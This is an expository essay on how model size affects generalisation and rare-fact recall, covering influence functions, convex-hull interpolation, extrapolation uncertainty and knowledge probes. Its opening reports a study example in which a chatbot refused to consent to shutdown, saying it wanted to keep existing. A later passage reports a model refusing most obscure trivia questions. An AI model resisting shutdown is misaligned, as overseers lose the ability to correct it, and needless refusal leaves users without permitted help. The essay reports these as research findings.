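Here f is the log-probability of the answer and L is the loss on the passage. Each gradient, marked ∇, points in the direction in parameter space in which that quantity rises fastest. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, so dividing by it gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. A passage scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so the team used an approximation.

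In one test, a chatbot would not consent to being shut down and said it wanted to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 training passages that most influenced this answer shared short strings with it but were at best vaguely related to it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about a coalition government with no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a scene where the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models also drew on more abstractly related passages in programming, mathematical reasoning and links between languages.

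But they also found that a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. This looks more like learning a sequence than learning a fact that the model can use in either direction, as a person who learns that A is the capital of B also knows which city is the capital of B.

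Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to arithmetic and simple algebra. They compared two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

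| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Different slope-method documents among those top 100s | 18 | 8 |

The first row is a poor guide to the effect of size, because the larger model's factual questions were more obscure. The slope questions, which ask how steep a line is between two points, were the same for both models. Documents that gave the method, as a formula or as computer code, appeared 38 times in the smaller model's lists and 51 times in the larger one's. The smaller model's 38 appearances came from 18 documents, about two each, while the larger model's 51 came from only 8, about six each. One would expect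 this if the larger model had a more unified procedure, although 20 questions and two models are a small sample.

Documents also tended to have similar influence on different reasoning questions of the same type, which was rarely true of factual questions. Control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern. This is evidence against the idea that models answer reasoning questions by retrieving the nearest solved example.

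Both studies searched only a fraction of the training data and left out the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside their sample, but think this unlikely for such simple sums. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions poorly match the effects of retraining and probably miss the moments when a network reorganizes itself, which is when one would expect it to acquire a rule. The slope questions are also new instances of a very common rule, so they show a model using a method but not extending it beyond what its training data cover.

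### The objection that the remaining patterns may be too hard

A model might learn some rules and still gain little from further growth. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, agrees that loss will keep falling, perhaps to its theoretical minimum, and that a model that captured every pattern in human text would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement is about how quickly those abilities would appear as models grow. Most of the abilities people care about could depend on the last small reduction in loss, so a model would need to grow by a hundred orders of magnitude, rather than one, to reach them.

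In Hoffmann's formula, halving the loss term for model size takes about 8 times as many parameters, and cutting it to a thousandth takes about 670 million times as many. If a kind of reasoning became worth learning only at that point, no one would ever build a model large enough to learn it, even if the scaling law held perfectly.

On this account, larger models mostly make existing abilities more reliable. GPT-3 produced longer stretches of sensible text than GPT-2 before contradicting itself, but the contradictions were just as absurd. GPT-3 also did about as well on most standard tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, though BERT-Large had extra training on each task and GPT-3 was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. Experiments by the researcher janus suggested that in translation these examples mainly helped GPT-3 identify what the tester wanted, whereas Gwern had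 treated its use of them as a new ability to learn tasks on the spot. A larger model may therefore score higher because it is better at identifying the task.

In a comment on the essay, janus replied that gradual improvement can still produce sudden success when one mistake ruins a long task, as in the chip-manufacturing example. Over 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never finishes, while one with 99% accuracy per step finishes 37% of the time. This answers the complaint that smooth gains are too small to matter, but it doesn't apply to steps the model cannot do at all.

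The two also disagreed about what GPT-3 had learned. In janus's tests, GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28% of the time when given a plain description of the task, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with a prompt that had no examples but looked like Python documentation. Janus took this to mean that the model had learned to sort but could not always use the skill. To nost, it suggested "compressed memorization", in which the model blends many half-remembered tutorials without learning a general procedure. The scores fit either explanation, but testing GPT-3 on lists much longer than any in the tutorials would distinguish them, because only a general procedure should still work on those lists.

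The essay predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of it. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic models produced in 2026, as Aaronson reported. The proof doesn't show that size alone was enough, since developers had also changed how they train models and how much computation models use to answer. By November 2021, nost no longer endorsed every claim in the essay and had added early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, in which some scores jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

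### Second thoughts among believers

In a 2022 follow-up, Gwern wrote that the scaling curves had still not bent. Sutskever had become more doubtful by November 2025. He told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student because developers train them on every problem they can find. People also learn mathematics and programming reliably, although evolution cannot have prepared them for either, and he thinks this suggests that people have a better way of learning than models do.

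Days later, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). His two positions are compatible if models do learn rules but need far more examples than people do to find them. That would still be a serious concession, because the extra examples don't exist where training data is sparse.

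In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024, last revised in June 2026), Gwern lists "superhuman prediction" among the oddities of current models and asks why they are "smart in such stupid ways". He now proposes training extremely large models on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with unusually large parameter changes at each step. He expects such a model to memorize little and generalize much better than existing ones. The plan still depends on size, but the usual way of training would no longer be enough. Gwern rates the idea as "unlikely" to be right.

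### What the view predicts

Long addition can test this view precisely. A model trained only on sums of up to three digits might learn the column procedure. If it gets each column right 99.9% of the time, it should solve 99.7% of three-digit sums and 98% of twenty-digit sums. A model that has instead stored answers, or learned a separate adder for each of the three columns, should fail at four digits. The view predicts that larger models trained on the same sums will behave more like the first model. If models of every size failed at the same length, the view would be wrong about addition, the case that suits it best.

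Other predictions follow for models that differ only in their number of parameters:

- The gap between the best and worst wording of the same task, such as 76% against 28% for sorting, should shrink.
- Accuracy on new combinations of familiar operations should rise towards accuracy on combinations seen in training.
- Models should need fewer examples of a rule before they can apply it to new cases. If that number stayed the same, extra parameters would not be helping with rare rules.

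Supporters of this view can explain away any failure by saying that the models were still too small, so researchers have to fix the range of sizes in advance. A hundredfold increase in parameters would be a fair choice because it cuts Hoffmann's size term to about a fifth. If none of these gaps narrowed over that range, no model that developers could afford to build would learn the rules.

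## The view that the two categories do not fit high-dimensional data

The debate so far assumes that people can tell which cases lie between a model's training examples and which lie beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this assumption in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, using a standard geometric definition of interpolation. They concluded that new cases almost never lie between training examples once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. By that definition, a network that recognizes a new photograph of a cat is almost always extrapolating.

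### The convex hull

For points on a flat sheet, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. In any number of dimensions, it contains every weighted average of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Under this definition, a new case is interpolation if it lies inside the hull of the training examples or on its boundary, and extrapolation if it lies outside.

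Suppose a training set has three examples, each described by two numbers: (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their hull is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside it, because it is half of the first example plus a quarter of each of the others. The point (4, 4) is outside, because the coordinates of any weighted average of these examples add up to at most 4. Marcus's 1998 definition would put (4, 4) inside the training space, since 4 appears in training for both coordinates. The hull is stricter because it can exclude new combinations of familiar values.

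### How many examples it takes to surround a new one

The number of dimensions is how many numbers describe each case. In one dimension, a new point is inside the hull of earlier examples if there is at least one on each side of it. The number of examples needed grows very quickly as dimensions are added. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, when d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier ones if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly falls outside if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is 2^50/100, or about 10^13, which is about eight times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text.

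The true requirement is far larger. The 1988 theorem concerns how many points one can draw before any falls inside the hull of the others, which happens long before the hull fills the ball. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) puts the threshold for filling the ball at about d^(d/2) points, or 10^100 in 100 dimensions. A refinement it cites implies that filling even half the ball takes about 10^93. For a solid cube the threshold is lower, at about 2.14^d, or 10^33. The correction strengthens the conclusion, because a developer could collect 10^13 examples but never 10^33.

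This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, 99.997% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius. Averaging several points usually gives a point nearer the centre, so the hull misses the outer layer where new points fall.

### Images and learned features

Real data do not fill a ball evenly. Photographs take up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and a few underlying factors, such as the camera angle, may account for much of the variation. Having few factors does not guarantee that a new photograph will lie inside the hull of earlier ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) illustrates this with a circle, which is one-dimensional because a single number, the angle, fixes each point on it. A new point on the circle lies outside the hull of any number of earlier points, unless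 it coincides with one of them, because the straight lines between those points pass inside the circle.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same in simulations. Even when the data lay along a one-dimensional path that bent through a larger space, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the path. When they confined the data to a flat four-dimensional space, adding more dimensions around it did not change the number needed.

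They then used images from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and from CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain photographs. They cut patches from the centre of each image, or shrank the whole image, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially as the number of pixels grew, and became negligible long before the patches reached full size.

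The team ran the images through ResNet18, an image-recognition network that describes each image with 512 numbers, and picked some of those numbers at random. They used these internal features because raw pixels might seem a less fair test.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

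Using all 512 features could lower these shares but not raise them, because a point inside the hull on every feature is also inside it on any 30 of them. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) also reports that test images fall outside the hull in a space of 64 learned features.

These experiments used images, but text is an even more extreme case. If we represent a passage as a list of 0s and 1s, with a slot for every possible token at every position, the passage is a corner of a high-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners, so every passage that does not appear word for word in the training data lies outside the hull. All four kinds of letter puzzle would count as extrapolation, including the common one, and so would a familiar word problem with a new name in it.

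### A boundary with almost everything on one side

The result refutes one version of the interpolation view, which is that networks succeed because new cases fall inside the hull of their training data. Image classifiers work well even though nearly all new cases fall outside it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes and ask for better geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, a blog post that sets out to reproduce one of their figures, Ruis (2021) says more bluntly that people should not use the two terms in this sense when they discuss generalization.

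Doing well on points outside the convex hull of the training data doesn't show that a network can handle novel structure. A new photograph of a cat and a screen of random static are both outside the hull, so this definition of extrapolation cannot explain why a classifier does well on the photograph and produces nonsense on the static. Chollet's argument also still holds, because "local generalization" requires examples close to the new case, not examples all around it.

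In data with fewer dimensions, knowing whether a case is inside the hull helps somewhat in predicting how well a model will handle it. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, trained three standard kinds of classifier on 109 datasets. The most accurate kind scored 0.88 on test cases inside the hull and 0.82 on those outside, where 1 is perfect. The other two kinds also did worse outside, by 0.04 and 0.09. But they point out that a case just outside the hull, close to training examples, can be easier to classify than one inside it where examples are sparse. The gap in scores may therefore be partly due to how far the test cases are from the training examples.

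### The reply: measure distance in the right representation

On a circle, the point at 45° lies outside the hull of the points at 0° and 90°, but it is halfway between them if each point is described by its angle alone. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argues that the many numbers in a trained network's last hidden layer similarly depend on a few underlying ones, and looks for the hull among those.

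The experiment used classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed those 128 values into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstructed them. Bonnasse-Gahot put the reconstructed values back into the classifier to see how much useful information survived. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve its accuracy, and in those small spaces almost all test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

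With 16 numbers, only about half did, so the hull could be compared with distance. Images close to a training image were more likely to be classified correctly, whether or not they were inside the hull, and distance predicted errors more reliably than the hull did. The link with distance was generally stronger in more accurate networks. In the simplest set of MNIST networks, which differed only in the width of one layer, the widest was the most accurate. Bonnasse-Gahot's explanation is that better networks represent new images closer to familiar ones, not that they extrapolate better.

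The finding about the hull may not carry over to language models. A classifier with ten categories can discard nearly everything about an image except its category, whereas a language model has to choose among many thousands of tokens and probably needs far more underlying dimensions. The finding about distance is more likely to hold, but it is hard to use as evidence for either side. A model that has learned the general rule for shifting letters may represent all shifts alike, so a shift it has never seen would look close to its training data. Chollet could call its success interpolation, while Gwern could call it learning the rule. A fair comparison of small and large models would measure distance for both in the same representation, chosen before anyone sees the results.

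### Other places to draw the line

Several definitions compete with the hull. Each is harder to apply when a developer keeps the training text private, as the leading ones do.

| Definition | A new case is familiar if | Main difficulty | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | It is a weighted average of training cases | Almost nothing qualifies | Nothing directly, since the check needs every training case |
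| Support | The source of the data could have produced it | Almost any sentence could appear on the web | Whether someone wrote the item after training ended |
| Local density | Many training cases are close to it | Someone must choose a measure of closeness | How often similar text occurs in public collections |
| Distance in a learned representation | The nearest training case has similar features | The answer depends on which model supplies the features | Distance to a sample of public text, using an open model |
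| Coverage of parts | Its parts all occur in training | Someone must decide what the parts are | Whether the parts are common in public text |

"Support" also has a narrower meaning, the set of passages that occurred in training. Nearly every prompt is familiar by the broad meaning, and nearly every long prompt is new by the narrow one. Neither meaning separates a new instance of an old rule from a new rule. Density and distance are more useful because they come in degrees. Researchers who predict the properties of materials also measure distance in a learned representation. But prompts that are close together can have very different answers, as with 1998 + 1 and 1999 + 1, whose answers differ in every digit.

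Coverage of parts comes closest to what the debate is about, since it can separate new combinations of familiar operations from operations that are absent from the training data. Experiments are needed to determine how much coverage a model needs before it can handle the remaining combinations. When the corpus is private, outsiders can show that a part is common but not that a combination is missing, because a puzzle that appears nowhere in public text might still be in licensed books or in practice problems that the developer generated. Writing a new puzzle after training ends rules out an exact copy in the training data, but the data could still contain a similar one.

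### Two functions that fit the same data

Knowing that a case is far from the data does not settle what the right answer is. An example adapted from Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, shows why. Suppose that each training example has two inputs, x and y, that y happens to be 1 in all of them, and that the output is always √(x² + 1). At least two functions fit these data perfectly:

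- A(x, y) = √(x² + 1)
- B(x, y) = √(x² + y²)

| x | y | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (as in training) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 (as in training) | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.12 | 5 |

More examples with y = 1 can never decide between A and B, so the learner must rely on an assumption. If it ignores any input that never varied, it will choose A. Ord thinks a preference for simple formulas would lead it to B, because B is just the distance from (0, 0) and doesn't need the arbitrary constant 1. Similarly, Marcus trained his networks only on strings ending in 0, which fit both "copy each digit" and "copy nine digits, then write 0". The networks behaved as if they had learned the second rule.

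Ord calls this kind of prediction hyperpolation. Interpolation makes predictions at points inside the convex hull of the data, extrapolation at points outside the hull but within the flat space that the data span, and hyperpolation at points outside that space. In 2024 Ord suspected that AI systems were poor at hyperpolation, partly because general-purpose models had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. Models have since produced new mathematical results, which removes that evidence, but we can't tell from a new result alone which of the three kinds of generalization it required.

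Ord also describes systems that turn a single photograph into a short video. A photograph contains no variation in time, so predicting the next frame is hyperpolation from that photograph. But the system has trained on many videos, and relative to those videos the task may be ordinary interpolation. The same ambiguity arises when a prompt gives a language model a few examples of a strange rule, because the answer may go far beyond those examples and still be close to something in the training text.

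Yousefzadeh connects the problem to model size. If a model has only just enough parameters to fit its training data, its behaviour outside the hull cannot change without worsening the fit. Extra parameters are therefore necessary for controlling what the model does there, but they are not sufficient, because infinitely many functions then fit the data equally well and differ elsewhere. Training loss is equally low for all of these functions, so the training method determines which one the model learns.

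### Extrapolation uncertainty

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define a measure of this ambiguity. They start with a class of models, such as all those that one design can produce with different parameter values. Within the class, they consider every pair of models that make identical predictions on all the training passages. The extrapolation uncertainty at distance δ is the largest disagreement between any such pair on any passage within δ of the training data:

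U(δ) = largest value of TV(P, Q) at any passage within distance δ

P and Q are the two models' probabilities for the next token. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of tokens, and runs from 0 to 1. The distance δ can be the number of token replacements needed to turn the new passage into a training passage. U is 0 when δ is 0, by definition, and never falls as δ grows, because a larger δ only adds passages to the comparison.

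In Marcus's example, a string ending in 1 is one replacement away from a training string. A model that copies every digit predicts with certainty that the output ends in 1, while a model that always ends with 0 predicts 0 with certainty. If the class contains both models, the uncertainty U(1) is 1, the highest possible value. If the design forces every model to treat all ten positions alike, two models that agree on the training strings must agree on every string, so the uncertainty is 0. An uncertainty of 0 means only that the models agree, and they can all share the same mistake.

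Under this definition, adding parameters cannot reduce extrapolation uncertainty if the larger design can reproduce every model the smaller one can, because its class then contains all the same pairs. When such larger models do better beyond their data, the reason must be that training tends to pick better functions from among those that fit. The preference for simplicity that Gwern conjectured would be one such tendency. U does not reflect such tendencies, because it depends on the worst pair in the class, however unlikely training is to produce either model.

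Cen and colleagues propose lowering the uncertainty by randomly altering the text before each prediction, for example by inserting synonyms, both in training and in use. If an unfamiliar passage and a familiar one lead to the same mixture of altered versions, the model must treat them alike, and the uncertainty disappears. This helps when the difference between the passages doesn't matter. In arithmetic, where changing one digit can change the answer, it would make the models agree on a wrong answer. In tests that involved unfamiliar prose but no unfamiliar rules, the method made continuations of web pages and stories by three models of up to 1.3 billion parameters more like human writing in nearly every comparison.

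Nobody can calculate U for a large language model, because that would mean comparing every pair of models in its class. A developer could estimate it roughly by training several models on the same text from different random starting values and comparing their answers to unfamiliar problems. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether larger models agree more often on these problems. The developer would also need to check the answers, since models can agree and still be wrong.

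## How much larger models gain on rare facts and concepts

Researchers can count the training documents that mention a fact, so they can directly test how well models recall rare ones, whereas it is hard to measure how far a puzzle lies from the training data. They have found that larger models recall more rare facts, but that for the rarest ones, even ten times the parameters adds only a few percentage points of accuracy. Most rare facts don't follow from any general rule, so these results only partly answer whether larger models handle new structure better.

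### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used name-recognition software to record which documents in 2.1 terabytes of training text mentioned which people, places and things. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, because 33% of the 300 matched documents the team read contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

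They compared these counts with the answers of BLOOM, a family of open models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves, so the team ran two checks. First, they measured how well people answered a similar set of questions when they could read the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. Second, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions. This removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy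 dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those that had few, because the first model already got most of them wrong. The retraining shows that relevant documents cause the model to learn the facts, at least at this model size.

Kandpal and colleagues then estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and a linear fit explained 98% of the variation. Extrapolating that fit, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction gives 10^15. Nobody could train a model of either size. Collecting more web text would not help much either, because five collections gathered differently covered the same facts to a very similar degree.

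### One curve for size and rarity

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combined size and rarity in a single formula. The team asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex database of research, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references, and an automated service compared each one's title, authors, year, journal and identifier with real works. The team multiplied the result by a relevance score to get a quality score between 0 and 1. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so the others tested it against human reviewers. It agreed with 94% of their ratings and never accepted an invented reference.

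The main analysis covers 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The fitted formula is:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest where its value is 0.5. Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency accounts for another 18%.

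The table gives the formula's predictions for three model sizes and three of the topics.

| Topic (number of works) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1.2 million) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Malaria prevention (13,463) | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters multiplies the score by about eight on the rarest topic and by about three on the most common one. But the gap between the two scores also grows, from 0.22 to 0.47. Whether larger models help most with rare material therefore depends on whether gains are measured as ratios or differences. The gap shrinks only once the score on the most common topic is near its maximum.

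The middle of the curve is nearly straight, so one can estimate there how much larger a model must be to make up for a topic being rarer. In the Llama family, ten times the parameters raised quality by about 0.22. Across all the dense models, ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. A model should therefore need about 10^(0.08/0.22), or 2.3, times the parameters to do as well on a topic that is ten times rarer. The full formula gives a slightly lower figure of about 2.0. For a topic 1,000 times rarer, the straight-line estimate is about 12 times the parameters, and the full formula gives about 9.

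This exchange rate is less useful near the ends of the curve. At the low end, models repeat one reference with small changes instead of producing partly remembered ones. Llama 3.2 1B, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. At the high end, nearly every reference is already correct. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion.

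Even 50 trillion is 20,000 times smaller than the 10^18 parameters that Kandpal's team projected, but the two figures are not directly comparable. BLOOM had to answer set questions, while the models in the newer study could list whichever references they knew best. The older study counted documents that mentioned a particular pair of names, and the newer one counted works on a whole topic. The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. The formula gives scores of 0.05 and 0.18 on rural school dropout at 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. A straight line through those two points would not reach 0.90 until about 3.5 × 10^16 parameters, roughly 1,000 times as many as the S-shaped curve requires. A line fitted to low-scoring models can therefore greatly overestimate the size needed. Nobody has tested whether BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions would have curved upwards in the same way.

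The formula leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and much of that comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have the same number of parameters, but they scored 0.32 and 0.05 overall. The number of works on a topic is also an imperfect measure of rarity, because it affects how many right answers there are. A model can name any of a million papers on climate change, but a topic with 32 works offers very few right answers. A second result partly avoids this problem by including only correct references. The median number of citations for the papers correctly referenced was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous papers.

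### Holding the data fixed

The models in these comparisons differ in more than size. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* by training their own models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the same mixture of ordinary web text and short biographies of 320,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer.

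Models below a certain size recalled almost nothing about these people, while slightly larger ones recalled more than 60% of the facts. The smaller the biographies' share of the training text, the larger a model had to be before it learned them. Repetition barely helped the small models. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost none of the facts after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and lowers its average loss more by using it to learn the rest of the text.

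This is the best evidence that size itself affects which facts a model learns. The sudden jumps also fit the smooth curve in the reference study. If each fact has its own threshold, the average over many facts of different rarity will rise gradually, just as average loss falls smoothly while the loss on single tokens drops in steps. But the experiment did not cover facts that a model sees only once or twice. The invented facts were rare only relative to the web text, and even in the mixture with the fewest biographies, each biography appeared about 100 times during training.

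### Rare concepts in images

The study of image-and-text models that Marcus cites is *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024). Developers had credited these models with "zero-shot" ability, meaning that they could handle concepts they had not been specifically trained on. To check how often the concepts had appeared in the training data, Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from standard tests, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", and counted the training images that had each concept in both the picture and the caption. They then tested ten CLIP models, which match images to descriptions, and 24 models that generate images.

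Performance on a concept rose by a fixed amount each time the number of training images showing it was multiplied by the same factor. If going from 100 images to 1,000 adds five points of accuracy, going to 10,000 adds another five, and going to 100,000 adds five more. More than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the data.

The team tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data are more likely to contain near-copies of their test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and examined a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower, but it still did better on more common concepts. The same pattern appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts. Parashar and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, also found that CLIP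 models do badly on rare concepts.

These results concern the amount of data, not model size. Another test in the same paper is more relevant to size. The researchers collected 130,000 new images of the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. All the models did worse than on ImageNet, a standard test of more common objects, by up to 20 percentage points. But among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved. This weakens the claim that scale helps only with common concepts, but it doesn't show that size was responsible, because the models also differed in their training data.

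### Estimating size from recall

The link between size and knowledge of rare facts is now close enough that Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate a model's size from the rare facts it knows. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model could not deduce, such as the year a museum opened or the specialism of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and size accounted for 91% of the variation between models.

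The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, and the gain from size differs greatly between them.

| Tier | Gain from ten times the parameters (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Model size makes a large difference in the middle tiers. Even small models can answer most questions in the first tier, while the largest open models can answer few in the last. This pattern results partly from how the questions were sorted. For example, a question went into tier 3 if a 32-billion-parameter model answered it correctly and a 7.6-billion-parameter model did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six reference models could answer. The low gain there still matters because it means that some facts remain out of reach across the full range of openly released model sizes.

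Li also found that a specific fact has to appear often for models to get it right, even when its subject is famous. For well-known institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. This supports counting documents that contain both halves of a fact, as Kandpal's team did.

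The paper's estimates of closed models' sizes were less reliable. Its first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the scoring code did not match its description and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably size closed models, and the revised version estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. Refusals add to the uncertainty. In one of the harder tiers, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%, so Sonnet 4's far lower overall score may not mean that it knows less.

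Among open models of the same size, those released in 2026 recall no more obscure facts than those released in 2023. Sturb and LawrenceC found this in every variation they tried. Better training methods have not yet made up for a lack of parameters on this kind of question. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, such as Mistral Large 4, the total parameter count predicts recall better than the active count.

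### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in different wordings and from both directions. For example, a model might know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

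In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that the model had not stored from 85% to 23%. Many of the newly stored facts were hard to reach, however. At the peak, 40% of all the facts were ones that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The leading models of late 2025 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, and rarity affected them mainly at the second stage:

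| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the least-visited pages | Facts from the most-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, out of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Extra recall when the model reasons first | 20 points | 11 points |

Test-time computation can therefore provide some of the gains that people usually expect from a larger model. The BLOOM models' low accuracy on rare questions may have come partly from failing to recall facts they had stored, in which case the projected 10^18 parameters would overstate the problem. But every fact in this test appears in Wikipedia, so most are less obscure than the hardest ones in Li's collection. In the most obscure tier of that collection, reasoning before answering made no difference, as one would expect if the models had never stored those facts.

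### Looking facts up

A model does not need to store a fact if it can read that fact in its prompt. Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and put the most relevant passages into the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters. When they supplied the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, most of all on rare questions. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people also had. When an ordinary search program chose three paragraphs instead, the gain was smaller but still largest for rare facts, even though the program was slightly worse at finding documents about them.

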